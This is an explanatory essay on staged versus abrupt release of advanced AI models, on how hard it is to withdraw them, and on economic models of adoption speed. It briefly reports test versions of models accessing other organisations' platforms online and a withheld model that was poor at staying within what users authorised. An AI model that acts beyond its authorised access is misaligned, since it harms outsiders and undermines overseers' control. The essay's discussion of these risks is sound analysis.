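# Gradual and abrupt deployment of advanced AI, and the difficulty of withdrawing systems once deployed

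## What makes a deployment gradual, abrupt or reversible?

Deploying an AI system means putting it into real use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that built it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release more capable models several times a year. For each release, the developer has to choose who gets the model, when they get it, and how to respond if it causes harm. These choices depend on each other, since a developer that can easily withdraw a model can reasonably release it with less evidence that it is safe than one that can't.

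OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages. The model was ready in June 2026, and OpenAI wrote that it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and that it believed in broad access. At the US government's request, however, it started with a small group of trusted partners, about 20 according to Constantin (2026), and told the government who they were. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It began opening the model to the general public on 9 July, after the Trump administration had approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

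A developer can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Three senses of "gradual"

People may call a release gradual for any of three reasons. The new model may be only slightly more capable than the one people already use. The developer may give access to a few users first and more later. Or the release may be slow, leaving users, competitors and regulators months or years to react.

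The size of each step in capability, the widening of access and the pace of release can vary independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company's public model solves 40 of the 100 tasks on a test, and that its next model solves 80. The company opens the new model to 20 vetted firms on 1 March, to 2,000 business customers on 8 March, to paying subscribers on 15 March and to everyone on 22 March. Access widens in four stages, so the company can fairly call the release staged. Yet the public goes from a 40-task model to an 80-task model in one jump, and three weeks is too short for, say, a school system to change how it sets exams. The company could instead have released eight models, each solving five more tasks than the last, and opened each one to everyone on its first day. Capability would then have risen in small steps, but access to each model would have been abrupt. That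 series could still have been slow or fast, depending on whether the eight models came out over two years or two months.

Like the first version of this schedule, the Sol release gave access in stages that took about two weeks. By contrast, OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model, was gradual in both capability and calendar time. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes how the company released four sizes of the model, from smallest to largest, over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Solaiman also points out that the stages have no standard length, and that serious research on social effects generally takes several weeks, months or even years. Two weeks with 20 partners may well be enough to find a security hole but is unlikely to reveal a slow change in how people work.

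Access depends on what developers let each group of users do, as well as on how many people can use a model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that it went first to select customers of a programme for authorised security work, and that all approved customers of the programme would follow over the coming weeks. Neither stage included the general public. That month Anthropic, a rival developer, released one model in two versions. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations that had passed a check and to some business customers through a security product. A developer can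 therefore release a model abruptly with safeguards in place while making a less restricted version available much more gradually.

The release date can also be misleading, because developers use and test their models in-house before any customer sees them. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported security incidents in which test versions of their technology accessed other organisations' platforms online. A model can therefore affect outsiders before its developer has decided who should have access to it.

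### Three kinds of reversibility

If a minister wants a public agency to stop using an AI model to process benefit claims, her ability to end the arrangement depends on three separate conditions: whether anyone can switch the system off (technical reversibility), whether the agency can manage without it (practical reversibility), and whether she can withstand the political consequences of ending it (political reversibility).

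Technical reversibility depends mostly on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The developer can therefore update the model, cut off a single customer or shut the model down for everyone. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer has no control over those copies and cannot decommission them, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

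Solaiman sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with intermediate arrangements between them. A developer may plan to move along these levels over time, but the plan can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, before the company had chosen to release them, and it could no longer recall the model.

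Practical reversibility depends on whether people can take over the work once a system is withdrawn. If the agency in the example has let its case workers go, it can still switch the system off, but claims will pile up because nobody there knows how to decide them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations tend to assume such skills will return on their own once a system is gone, but may find themselves short of skilled staff and of confidence in human judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction when discussing an "off switch", noting that it can be technically possible to stop a system even when there is strong practical pressure to keep it running.

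Political reversibility concerns the consequences of withdrawal for whoever must decide on it. A minister may have promised savings or may fear headlines about a backlog. A company may fear lost revenue and angry customers. These consequences can differ from those for users. A company may withdraw a product that its customers miss badly, because the loss falls on them, while a minister may keep a system that her own staff would gladly drop, because ending it would mean admitting a mistake. She may also lack the power to end it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, lists legal authority among the requirements for controlling a technology, along with technical competency, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support.

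How reversible a deployment is depends on whether anyone can switch the system off, and on the practical and political difficulties of doing so. All three factors are matters of degree. The difficulties hardly matter if nobody can switch the system off, but if somebody can, they determine whether anybody will.

Ending a deployment also does not necessarily undo its effects. Frimpong describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and it had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, well after the authority had stopped using the algorithm. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Although the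 algorithm was reversible in every sense above, much of what happened to the families could not be undone.

### Withdrawal, rollback and retirement

Three events can all look like "taking a model away", and they are very different as evidence about reversibility.

A withdrawal ends access to a system that people are using, either by the developer's choice or on a government's order. Users may have no replacement. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. Users lose whatever the newer version added but keep a working service, so a rollback is much less disruptive, provided that the developer has kept the earlier version in running order and that it doesn't have the same fault. Routine retirement is the scheduled end of an old version, usually after a successor is available. Developers may give the earliest retirement date at launch. For example, TecAdmin lists Claude Fable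 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, as due for retirement no sooner than 9 November 2027.

Developers often retire models, but this is weak evidence that they can withdraw one whenever they need to. Retirement comes with notice, and most users move on to something newer. A withdrawal after an accident might come overnight and leave users with something worse or with nothing. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is not an example of gradual, abrupt or reversible deployment, at least as far as the public is concerned, because OpenAI made it before a general release, when no outside customer yet relied on the model.

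### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing of that decision matters because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem, which is worst at the start, with a power problem, which grows as people adopt the technology. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) notes that ethical advice likewise comes either too soon, when it is speculative, or too late to shape much.

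The information problem is acute for AI because developers sell general-purpose models without knowing everything people will do with them. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that turns out to be good at giving convincing medical advice, although nobody developed it for that or checked whether the advice was right. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that generative AI spread faster than policy could develop, and that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

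On the power problem, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm. Late change is expensive, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users may not accept it once they have grown accustomed to a technology and built social practices around it.

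Collingridge's power problem should be less severe for any single version of an AI model than for the technologies he had in mind. He drew heavily on nuclear power, and a power station lasts for decades, while an AI developer replaces its models within a year or two. But this turnover does much less to make the use of AI for a given job reversible, since an office that has changed its model five times may still have no way of working without one.

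*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that historical experience refutes the extreme reading of the dilemma, that nobody can ever control a new technology in time. Some new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms, such as the emission of a known pollutant, so regulators can foresee the harm without fully understanding the technology. In civil aviation and nuclear power the risks are harder to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulation also often arrives late and then catches up, but the article says this works only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

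General-purpose AI fits these favourable cases only in part. The same article's list of technologies whose risks have been hard to manage includes those with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" and those whose dangers depend on how people respond to them. That is a good description of a model that can write software, give advice and hold a conversation. But a few companies host most of the strongest models, which gives them and governments some of the control that exists in aviation, except over models whose weights are openly released.

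Collingridge still saw some hope of control, but Genus and Stirling find that the many authors who cite his dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work. He thought people should judge a decision partly by its control cost, the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. A decision tolerates error well if people can discover and correct a mistake quickly, and if the mistake costs little more than the right choice. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all make a decision less tolerant of error. He therefore preferred to proceed in increments and keep alternatives open, and he accepted that this might mean giving up some economies of scale.

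For a model release, this favours a hosted preview for 20 customers over a launch to everyone, as long as the preview lasts long enough for someone to learn from it. It gives less help in deciding who should make the decision. Genus and Stirling fault Collingridge for not saying who counts as affected by a technology or how they would gain influence over it. Staged release has the same gap, since the developer, sometimes with a government, picks the first users, who may not include the people the model affects.

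## Why might releasing AI in small steps reduce risk?

Collingridge favored small steps for technology in general. OpenAI makes a similar case for AI. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses its experience with each one to prepare the next. In a 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans) would be better than a sudden one. It said a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. The company also wanted to avoid situations in which society has only one chance to get something right.

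OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, but now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The post concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

### The argument in five premises

Neither post lays the argument out step by step, but it needs five premises:

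1. AI progress is continuous, so each new system is only somewhat more capable than the one before.
2. Real use reveals dangers and failures that testing before release misses.
3. What a developer learns from one system helps it make the next one safe.
4. People and institutions adapt between releases.
5. Mistakes with early systems are cheap, because those systems can't do much damage.

If all five premises hold, society will be better prepared for dangerous systems than if developers had worked in secret and released only the final product. But the premises depend on each other. If capability jumps, lessons from the last system may not fit the new one, and the first mistake with the new one may cause serious harm. Even if capability rises smoothly, releases may come too fast for institutions such as schools to adapt.

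### The size of the steps

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubts that OpenAI can always work this way, since some of its systems may differ greatly from anything it has deployed before (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if AI becomes useful gradually, there can be "phase changes" between models, after which earlier precautions stop working or no longer match the threats.

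A fairly smooth rise in ability can produce a change like this. Suppose that breaking into a bank's computers takes ten independent steps, and that a model must get every one right. A model that manages each step 80% of the time will complete the attack in about 11% of attempts. A successor that manages each step 95% of the time will complete it in about 60%.

OpenAI could reply that holding models back would make the jumps bigger, because the public would go straight from a weak model to a strong one without any experience of those in between. This is true however unevenly the technology advances, and it is a good reason not to save up improvements for one large release. But releasing often can't make a step small if a single training run produces a large gain. In its 2023 post, OpenAI expected that AI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and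 that even a transition that started slowly would go fast in its final stages. If so, the steps would be largest when mistakes would do the most harm.

Belief in continuity can also shift the burden of proof onto people who raise concerns. The 2025 post attributed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to the company's old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, denied this. Nolan quotes his worry that, under the post's approach, people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. Mowshowitz argues that with exponential progress, people who wait for visible effects will inevitably respond too late. If a harm doubles every four months and a government takes a year to respond, the harm will be eight times as large by the time the response begins.

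### What real use can teach

OpenAI defended learning from use in 2023 by arguing that most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, which makes it very difficult to plan without experience. It was still defending the policy in January 2026, when Ziad Reslan, a member of its product policy staff, explained the rationale on a podcast. Frazier and Reslan (2026) also discussed there whether the policy had always worked as intended.

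OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Before restoring limited access, it also worked on the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

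The example is good evidence that real use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because OpenAI found these failures through internal use. The difference matters because the harshest critics of iterative deployment object that the public bears the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, saw the approach as an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in isolation.

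Chaudhry and Marcus have a strong point about failures that a company's own staff can find. But some problems appear only with more users, or more varied ones. Testing by a few hundred engineers won't show how teenagers use a chatbot at night, or what happens to a labour market when thousands of firms adopt the same model. OpenAI also accepted in 2025 that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even relative to their benefits. In that case, it might test a model only in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed rather than the AI itself. Each of these restrictions protects the public, but the developer learns less about ordinary use.

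Lessons from earlier models may also not apply to later ones. OpenAI called insights from earlier models and different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) gives the extreme example of someone studying the safety of industrial robot arms in the 1970s, who would have learned nothing useful for today's AI. When he wrote, researchers could study how to stop a language model from saying offensive things, but not how to stop an AI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could invent them. They could only hope that some of their insights would apply to later systems.

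Trager thought OpenAI was moving away from theory and mathematical proof of safety and towards testing, and he found it strange to rely less on any available tool. Theory is clearly useful if experience with one generation of models may not transfer to the next.

### Waiting for society to adapt

Alexander accepts that adaptation is valuable, but his main objection is that OpenAI doesn't wait for it. He argues that a company that really wanted society to adjust to each system would release one, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned everything they could, and then release another. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them.

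Requiring full adaptation before each release is too strict a test, since society may not have fully adapted even to cars. But the objection also holds under a looser test, because neither of OpenAI's posts names any sign of adaptation that the company would wait for before its next release. The strongest reply is that a company that waits alone will lose its place to competitors that don't, so the dispute becomes one about racing between companies.

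How long a developer should wait depends on what adaptation involves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of availability. This excludes measures that change what AI can do or who can get it, such as safety training or staged release. In the paper's main example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can make the emails less likely to work by training staff and restricting access to the files (defence). It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft, for example by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand (remedy).

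Adaptation of this kind takes deliberate work. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it works. In Britain, pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits, safety campaigns and people's own caution. Measures against smoking took decades, even after the harm was widely understood. Adapting to AI is harder in some respects, because AI changes quickly and often contributes to harm indirectly. Some damage may also be hard to repair if the response comes late. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass job losses leading to social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

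Releasing AI in stages is sensible because it gives society more time to adapt, but a stage that lasts a few weeks achieves little of this. No legislature is likely to pass a law in that time, and few hospitals could retrain their staff.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. During this period, people know what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Her argument is that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. Governments may be able to track the few companies at the frontier, but they can't permanently stop an ability from spreading without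 ever more invasive controls.

For example, suppose evaluators can tell in January that the next generation of models will help a novice attack hospital networks. One company releases such a model in June, through its own servers and with safeguards, and another publishes the weights of a comparable model the following March. The forecast gives hospitals a 14-month buffer to prepare before the weights are published. If nobody had noticed the ability until the June release, they would have had nine months.

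Toner sees two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can get better at forecasting it, for example by testing how much models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Small steps in capability should help with forecasting, since a model that almost succeeds at a task suggests that a later one will succeed. Staged access also lets defenders use a capability before attackers can. An article in Lawfare argues that what it calls managed access to models that find security flaws gives defenders a head start on finding and fixing flaws and distributing patches. But the article also notes that AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than developing patches. Developers still have to test each patch carefully, and the administrators who install it have to keep their systems running for users.

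The buffer may be short. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Another Lawfare article says that once one developer has built a frontier system, a handful of rivals can often do the same within months.

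These figures measure different things. A rival may catch up within months but keep its model on its own servers, in which case the capability is not yet freely available. But each additional developer might publish its model's weights or lose control of them. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Defenders would therefore be unwise to count on more than a year or so, and some of the preparations Toner suggests, such as reworking the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, could easily take longer.

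Toner acknowledges that someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer, and that several threats may arrive at once. She also limits her proposal to misuse by people. Society has long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but none of adapting to machines smarter than humans, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. The adaptation argument for small steps is therefore strongest for hacking and similar threats, and weakest for the loss of control over AI that worries many of OpenAI's critics.

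### Cheap mistakes and the race

In 2023 OpenAI supported releasing AI early so that society could work out what it wanted from the technology "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI acknowledged that this reason stops applying as models improve. It said it would significantly change its plans if releases came to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. Alexander compares this to an oil company promising to take climate change seriously once it becomes a real threat. He doubts that the danger will begin at a single, easily noticed point, and asks whether a company with profits at stake would keep waiting for final proof.

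A release can also cause problems even if the model itself is harmless. Users may come to depend on it before anyone finds its faults. Alexander's larger concern is that progress on harmless chatbots brings dangerous systems closer. He notes that the forecast for superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the change was probably an overreaction, so the figures illustrate the loss of research time better than they measure it.

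Defenders of early release reply that time close to powerful AI is more useful than time long before it. Alexander reconstructs three versions of this view, though he had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning. First, a careful company that stays ahead now can use its lead later to slow down when there are dangerous systems to study. Second, fast research now may use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress depends on computing hardware, which grows slowly and visibly. Third, a frightening but limited accident might come five years before the most dangerous systems rather than five months, which would give governments time to respond.

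Suppose that going faster now loses *a* years of early preparation and has a probability *p* of gaining *b* years close to powerful AI. If an early year is worth *E* and a late year *L*, going faster is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* × *L* is greater than *a* × *E*. With four early years lost and an even chance of gaining one late year, the late year must be worth more than eight early ones. It might be, if almost nothing useful can be learned from weak systems. But that would also undermine the premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next, so defenders of iterative deployment can rely on this argument only to a limited extent.

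Alexander doubts that the extra time will appear. He writes that DeepMind thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, and within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. Safety researchers told him that they were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also requires companies to slow down when their products are most valuable, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 post that it would probably be important for developers to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures.

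His evidence on leads is persuasive, and the more recent observation that rivals catch up within months supports it. But it counts against racing more than against small steps. A developer could build models more slowly and still release each one, so that the public never faces a large jump. A single company gains little safety by slowing down if its rivals keep their pace, which is why regulation or agreement between developers matters so much to the argument.

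### What surveyed experts said

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts on 27 safety measures, including staged deployment, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 people and received 76 complete responses (25%). Respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

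Staged deployment did not make the final list of eight priority measures. Each of those eight had majority agreement in every risk area, and more than 40% of respondents put each in their top ten. For example, 62% to 87% of experts agreed with third-party audits before deployment, depending on the risk, and 70% to 91% agreed with reporting safety incidents. The experts did not necessarily reject staged deployment, since at least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, and most measures had majority support for at least some risks.

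In their comments, several experts favoured releasing in stages because developers could watch real effects on a small scale, catch unforeseen risks and adapt their safeguards before a full release. Some pointed out that other industries already do this. Others replied that a small trial can miss risks that appear only at scale or among more diverse users, and that a malicious user can wait for the full release. Several noted that the approach does not work for open models. Individual experts worried that early access would be unequal, or that a trial that revealed no problems would create false assurance.

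Delaying a release can reduce risk even when malicious users wait for it, if defenders use the time to fix flaws that those users would have exploited. If nobody uses the time, the objection that malicious users can wait is right, and the delay achieves very little.

The ratings deserve some caution. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These are generous assumptions for a practice that developers mostly run themselves. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those approached. Respondents also had no data on past results when they judged how well the measures might work.

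The survey also covered only part of OpenAI's argument. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts about widening access in stages, not about the size of each step in capability. An earlier list, which 15 workshop participants rated, included a measure against capability jumps. Under that measure, developers would not deploy models far more capable than any existing ones, and would increase training compute by, for example, no more than three times at each step. It was not among the 27 measures that the 76 experts assessed.

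## What do economic models say about the best speed?

A pilot delays most people's access to a system, which is a loss if the system turns out to be safe. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the pilot reveals and whether anyone could withdraw a harmful system after a full release. Economists have built several models of the choice between a pilot and an immediate full release, and an invented example with two periods shows most of their disagreements.

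### A pilot or a full release

Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being harmful. With everyone using it, society gains 10 per period if it is safe and loses 30 per period if it is harmful. A government can allow a full release at once or start with a pilot at one tenth of the scale, which brings one tenth of the gains or losses. Either way, everyone knows by the end of the first period whether the system is harmful. If it is, the government tries to end its use and succeeds with probability *r*.

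A full release has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the first period. In the second, a safe system brings another 10, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8. A harmful system causes another 30 in harm only if the government fails to end its use, which subtracts 0.2 × 30 × (1 − *r*) = 6 − 6*r*. The total for both periods is 4 + 6*r*.

The pilot is worth only 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 in the first period. If the system is safe, the government then releases it to everyone, which again adds 8. If it is harmful, the government never expands it, so at most the pilot continues. That adds −0.2 × 3 × (1 − *r*), or −0.6 + 0.6*r*. The three amounts add up to 7.6 + 0.6*r*.

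The pilot is therefore better when *r* is below two thirds. If nobody can ever end harmful use, the pilot is worth 7.6 and full release is worth 4. If the government can always end it, full release is worth 10 and the pilot 8.2. Starting with the pilot gives up 1.8 in the first period (2 minus 0.2) and avoids an expected loss of 5.4 × (1 − *r*) in the second. Economists call this benefit an option value, because the government keeps the option of never going to full scale. The pilot adds no option value when *r* is 1, because a government that can always withdraw the system has the same option after a full release.

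These results assume that the pilot reveals the truth. If it reveals nothing, the government faces the same odds in the second period as in the first, and a full release in the second period is worth 2. The pilot is then worth 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 in total, which is less than an immediate full release, worth at least 4 whatever the value of *r*. Most real pilots fall somewhere between these two cases. If the pilot has a probability *s* of revealing the truth, it is worth 2.2 + *s* × (5.4 + 0.6*r*). For the pilot to be worth more than an immediate full release, *s* has to be more than a third when nobody can end harmful use, and more than 84% when the government has an even chance of ending it.

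### When time alone brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, every sector would like to go back to the old one, but some can't. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to stop language models being used even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

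In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger just by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, and the likelihood falls at the same rate whether all sectors use the technology or none do. They assume this for simplicity, but also argue that people can often recognise potential misuses without widespread adoption.

A sector should switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected cost of getting stuck. Let *k* be the output of the old technology as a fraction of the output of the new one, and assume, as in the paper's numerical example, that the new technology suits all sectors equally well. The condition for switching is then:

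1 − *k* > μλη × [*k*/(ρ − *g*₀) + (δ − 1)/(ρ − *g*)]

The left side is the extra output per year. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the probability that a sector using the new technology can't switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology. It consists of the old technology's output, which the sector gives up for good, and the yearly damage δ (as a multiple of the new technology's output) beyond what the new technology produces. The discount rate is ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at rates *g*₀ and *g*.

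Solving for δ gives the damage threshold, the level of damage below which a sector should adopt:

*L* = 1 + (ρ − *g*) × [(1 − *k*)/(μλη) − *k*/(ρ − *g*₀)]

As the years pass without a disaster, μ falls. The new technology's lead over the old one also grows, so *k* falls too. Both changes raise the threshold, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt first and the most dangerous last. If η were zero, the right side of the switching condition would be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. In this model, delay is therefore worthwhile only because sectors might fail to switch back.

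For their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck, with damage of between one and five times their output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Putting these values into the formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted by each date:

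| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Share adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growing case and almost 60 in the faster-growing one. These times are very sensitive to the chance of getting stuck. Lowering that chance from 50% to 25% raises the share adopting after 30 years in the slower-growing case from 29% to 73%.

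Adoption in the table starts slowly and then accelerates, a shape that Acemoglu and Lensman call convex and find to be typical. It accelerates because the threshold depends on 1/μ, which rises by 12.5 when μ falls from 8% to 4% and by 25 when μ falls from 4% to 2%. However, their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that learning can favour adoption that slows over time if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much harm it does there.

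Their most surprising result, also in the table, is that although the faster-growing technology is slightly ahead after 20 years, society should adopt it more slowly from then on. One reason is that they assume damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology also becomes dangerous faster. The other is that with rapid growth most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

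This result holds only if the damage is large and proportional to what the technology produces. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth should speed up adoption. The same is true if the damage is a fixed amount, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in the appendix. Proportional damage is plausible for deliberate misuse, since a model that writes better also writes better disinformation, but less plausible for ordinary mistakes, which may become rarer as a system improves.

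In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt its applications in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

The 40-year figure illustrates the mechanism but is not much use as a forecast. The 20% chance of disaster, for instance, is simply twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. In the model, the technology also keeps improving at the same rate while nobody uses it. Schools that wait 30 years would then go straight from the old technology to a very advanced new one, at no cost in the model. OpenAI says it releases models early to avoid this kind of jump.

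### When knowledge comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the idea that society can learn about AI's harms without using it, which he calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, people learn about these harms by using AI. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full use, *x*, that the government allows. A release at one tenth of full use therefore has a one in ten chance of revealing the harm in that period.

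If a trial at a fraction *x* of full scale reveals no harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − *x*)/[μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ]. If the probability starts at 20%, a trial that reveals no harm at one tenth of full scale lowers it only to 18.4%, and one at half scale lowers it to 11.1%.

Gans first assumes that the government can always reverse adoption. Let *b* be the benefit of full use per period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, and *v* the weight on the second period. Full adoption from the start is worth *b* − μ*d* + *v*(1 − μ)*b*, because a harmful system stays in use for only one period. This is positive when μ is below (1 + *v*)*b*/(*d* + *vb*). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff expression gives a plus.) If nobody could learn whether AI was harmful, adoption would be worthwhile only when μ was below *b*/*d*.

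In the invented example, *b* is 10 and *d* is 40, because a harmful system causes a net loss of 30 even after its benefit of 10. If both periods count equally, full release is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm with learning, but only up to 25% without it. At 40%, society expects to lose 6 in the first period and gain 6 in the second, because it withdraws the system if it proves harmful. Learning therefore favours faster release in this example, and a partial release is never best.

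The answer changes if withdrawal may fail. Under Gans's learning rule, a first-period release of size *x* in the invented example is worth 2 + 8*x* − 6(1 − *r*)*x*², where *r* is the chance that harmful use can be ended. The last term is the loss from discovering harm and being unable to stop it. Gans considers only fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption, but the formula also covers the cases in between. If nobody can end harmful use, the best first step is two thirds of full scale, which is worth 4.67, compared with 4 for full release and 2.74 for the one-tenth pilot. Once *r* reaches one third, full release is best. The pilot did well when it always revealed the truth, but under this rule it is worth less than full release at every value of *r*.

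When release is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious but can make a pessimistic one bolder. The government in the example is optimistic, since it would release the system to everyone if it could learn nothing. If the chance of harm is instead 26%, full use brings an expected loss, so a government that could learn nothing would not release the system at all. Under Gans's rule, though, a release at 47% of full scale is worth 1.36 over the two periods, because finding no harm would justify expanding use.

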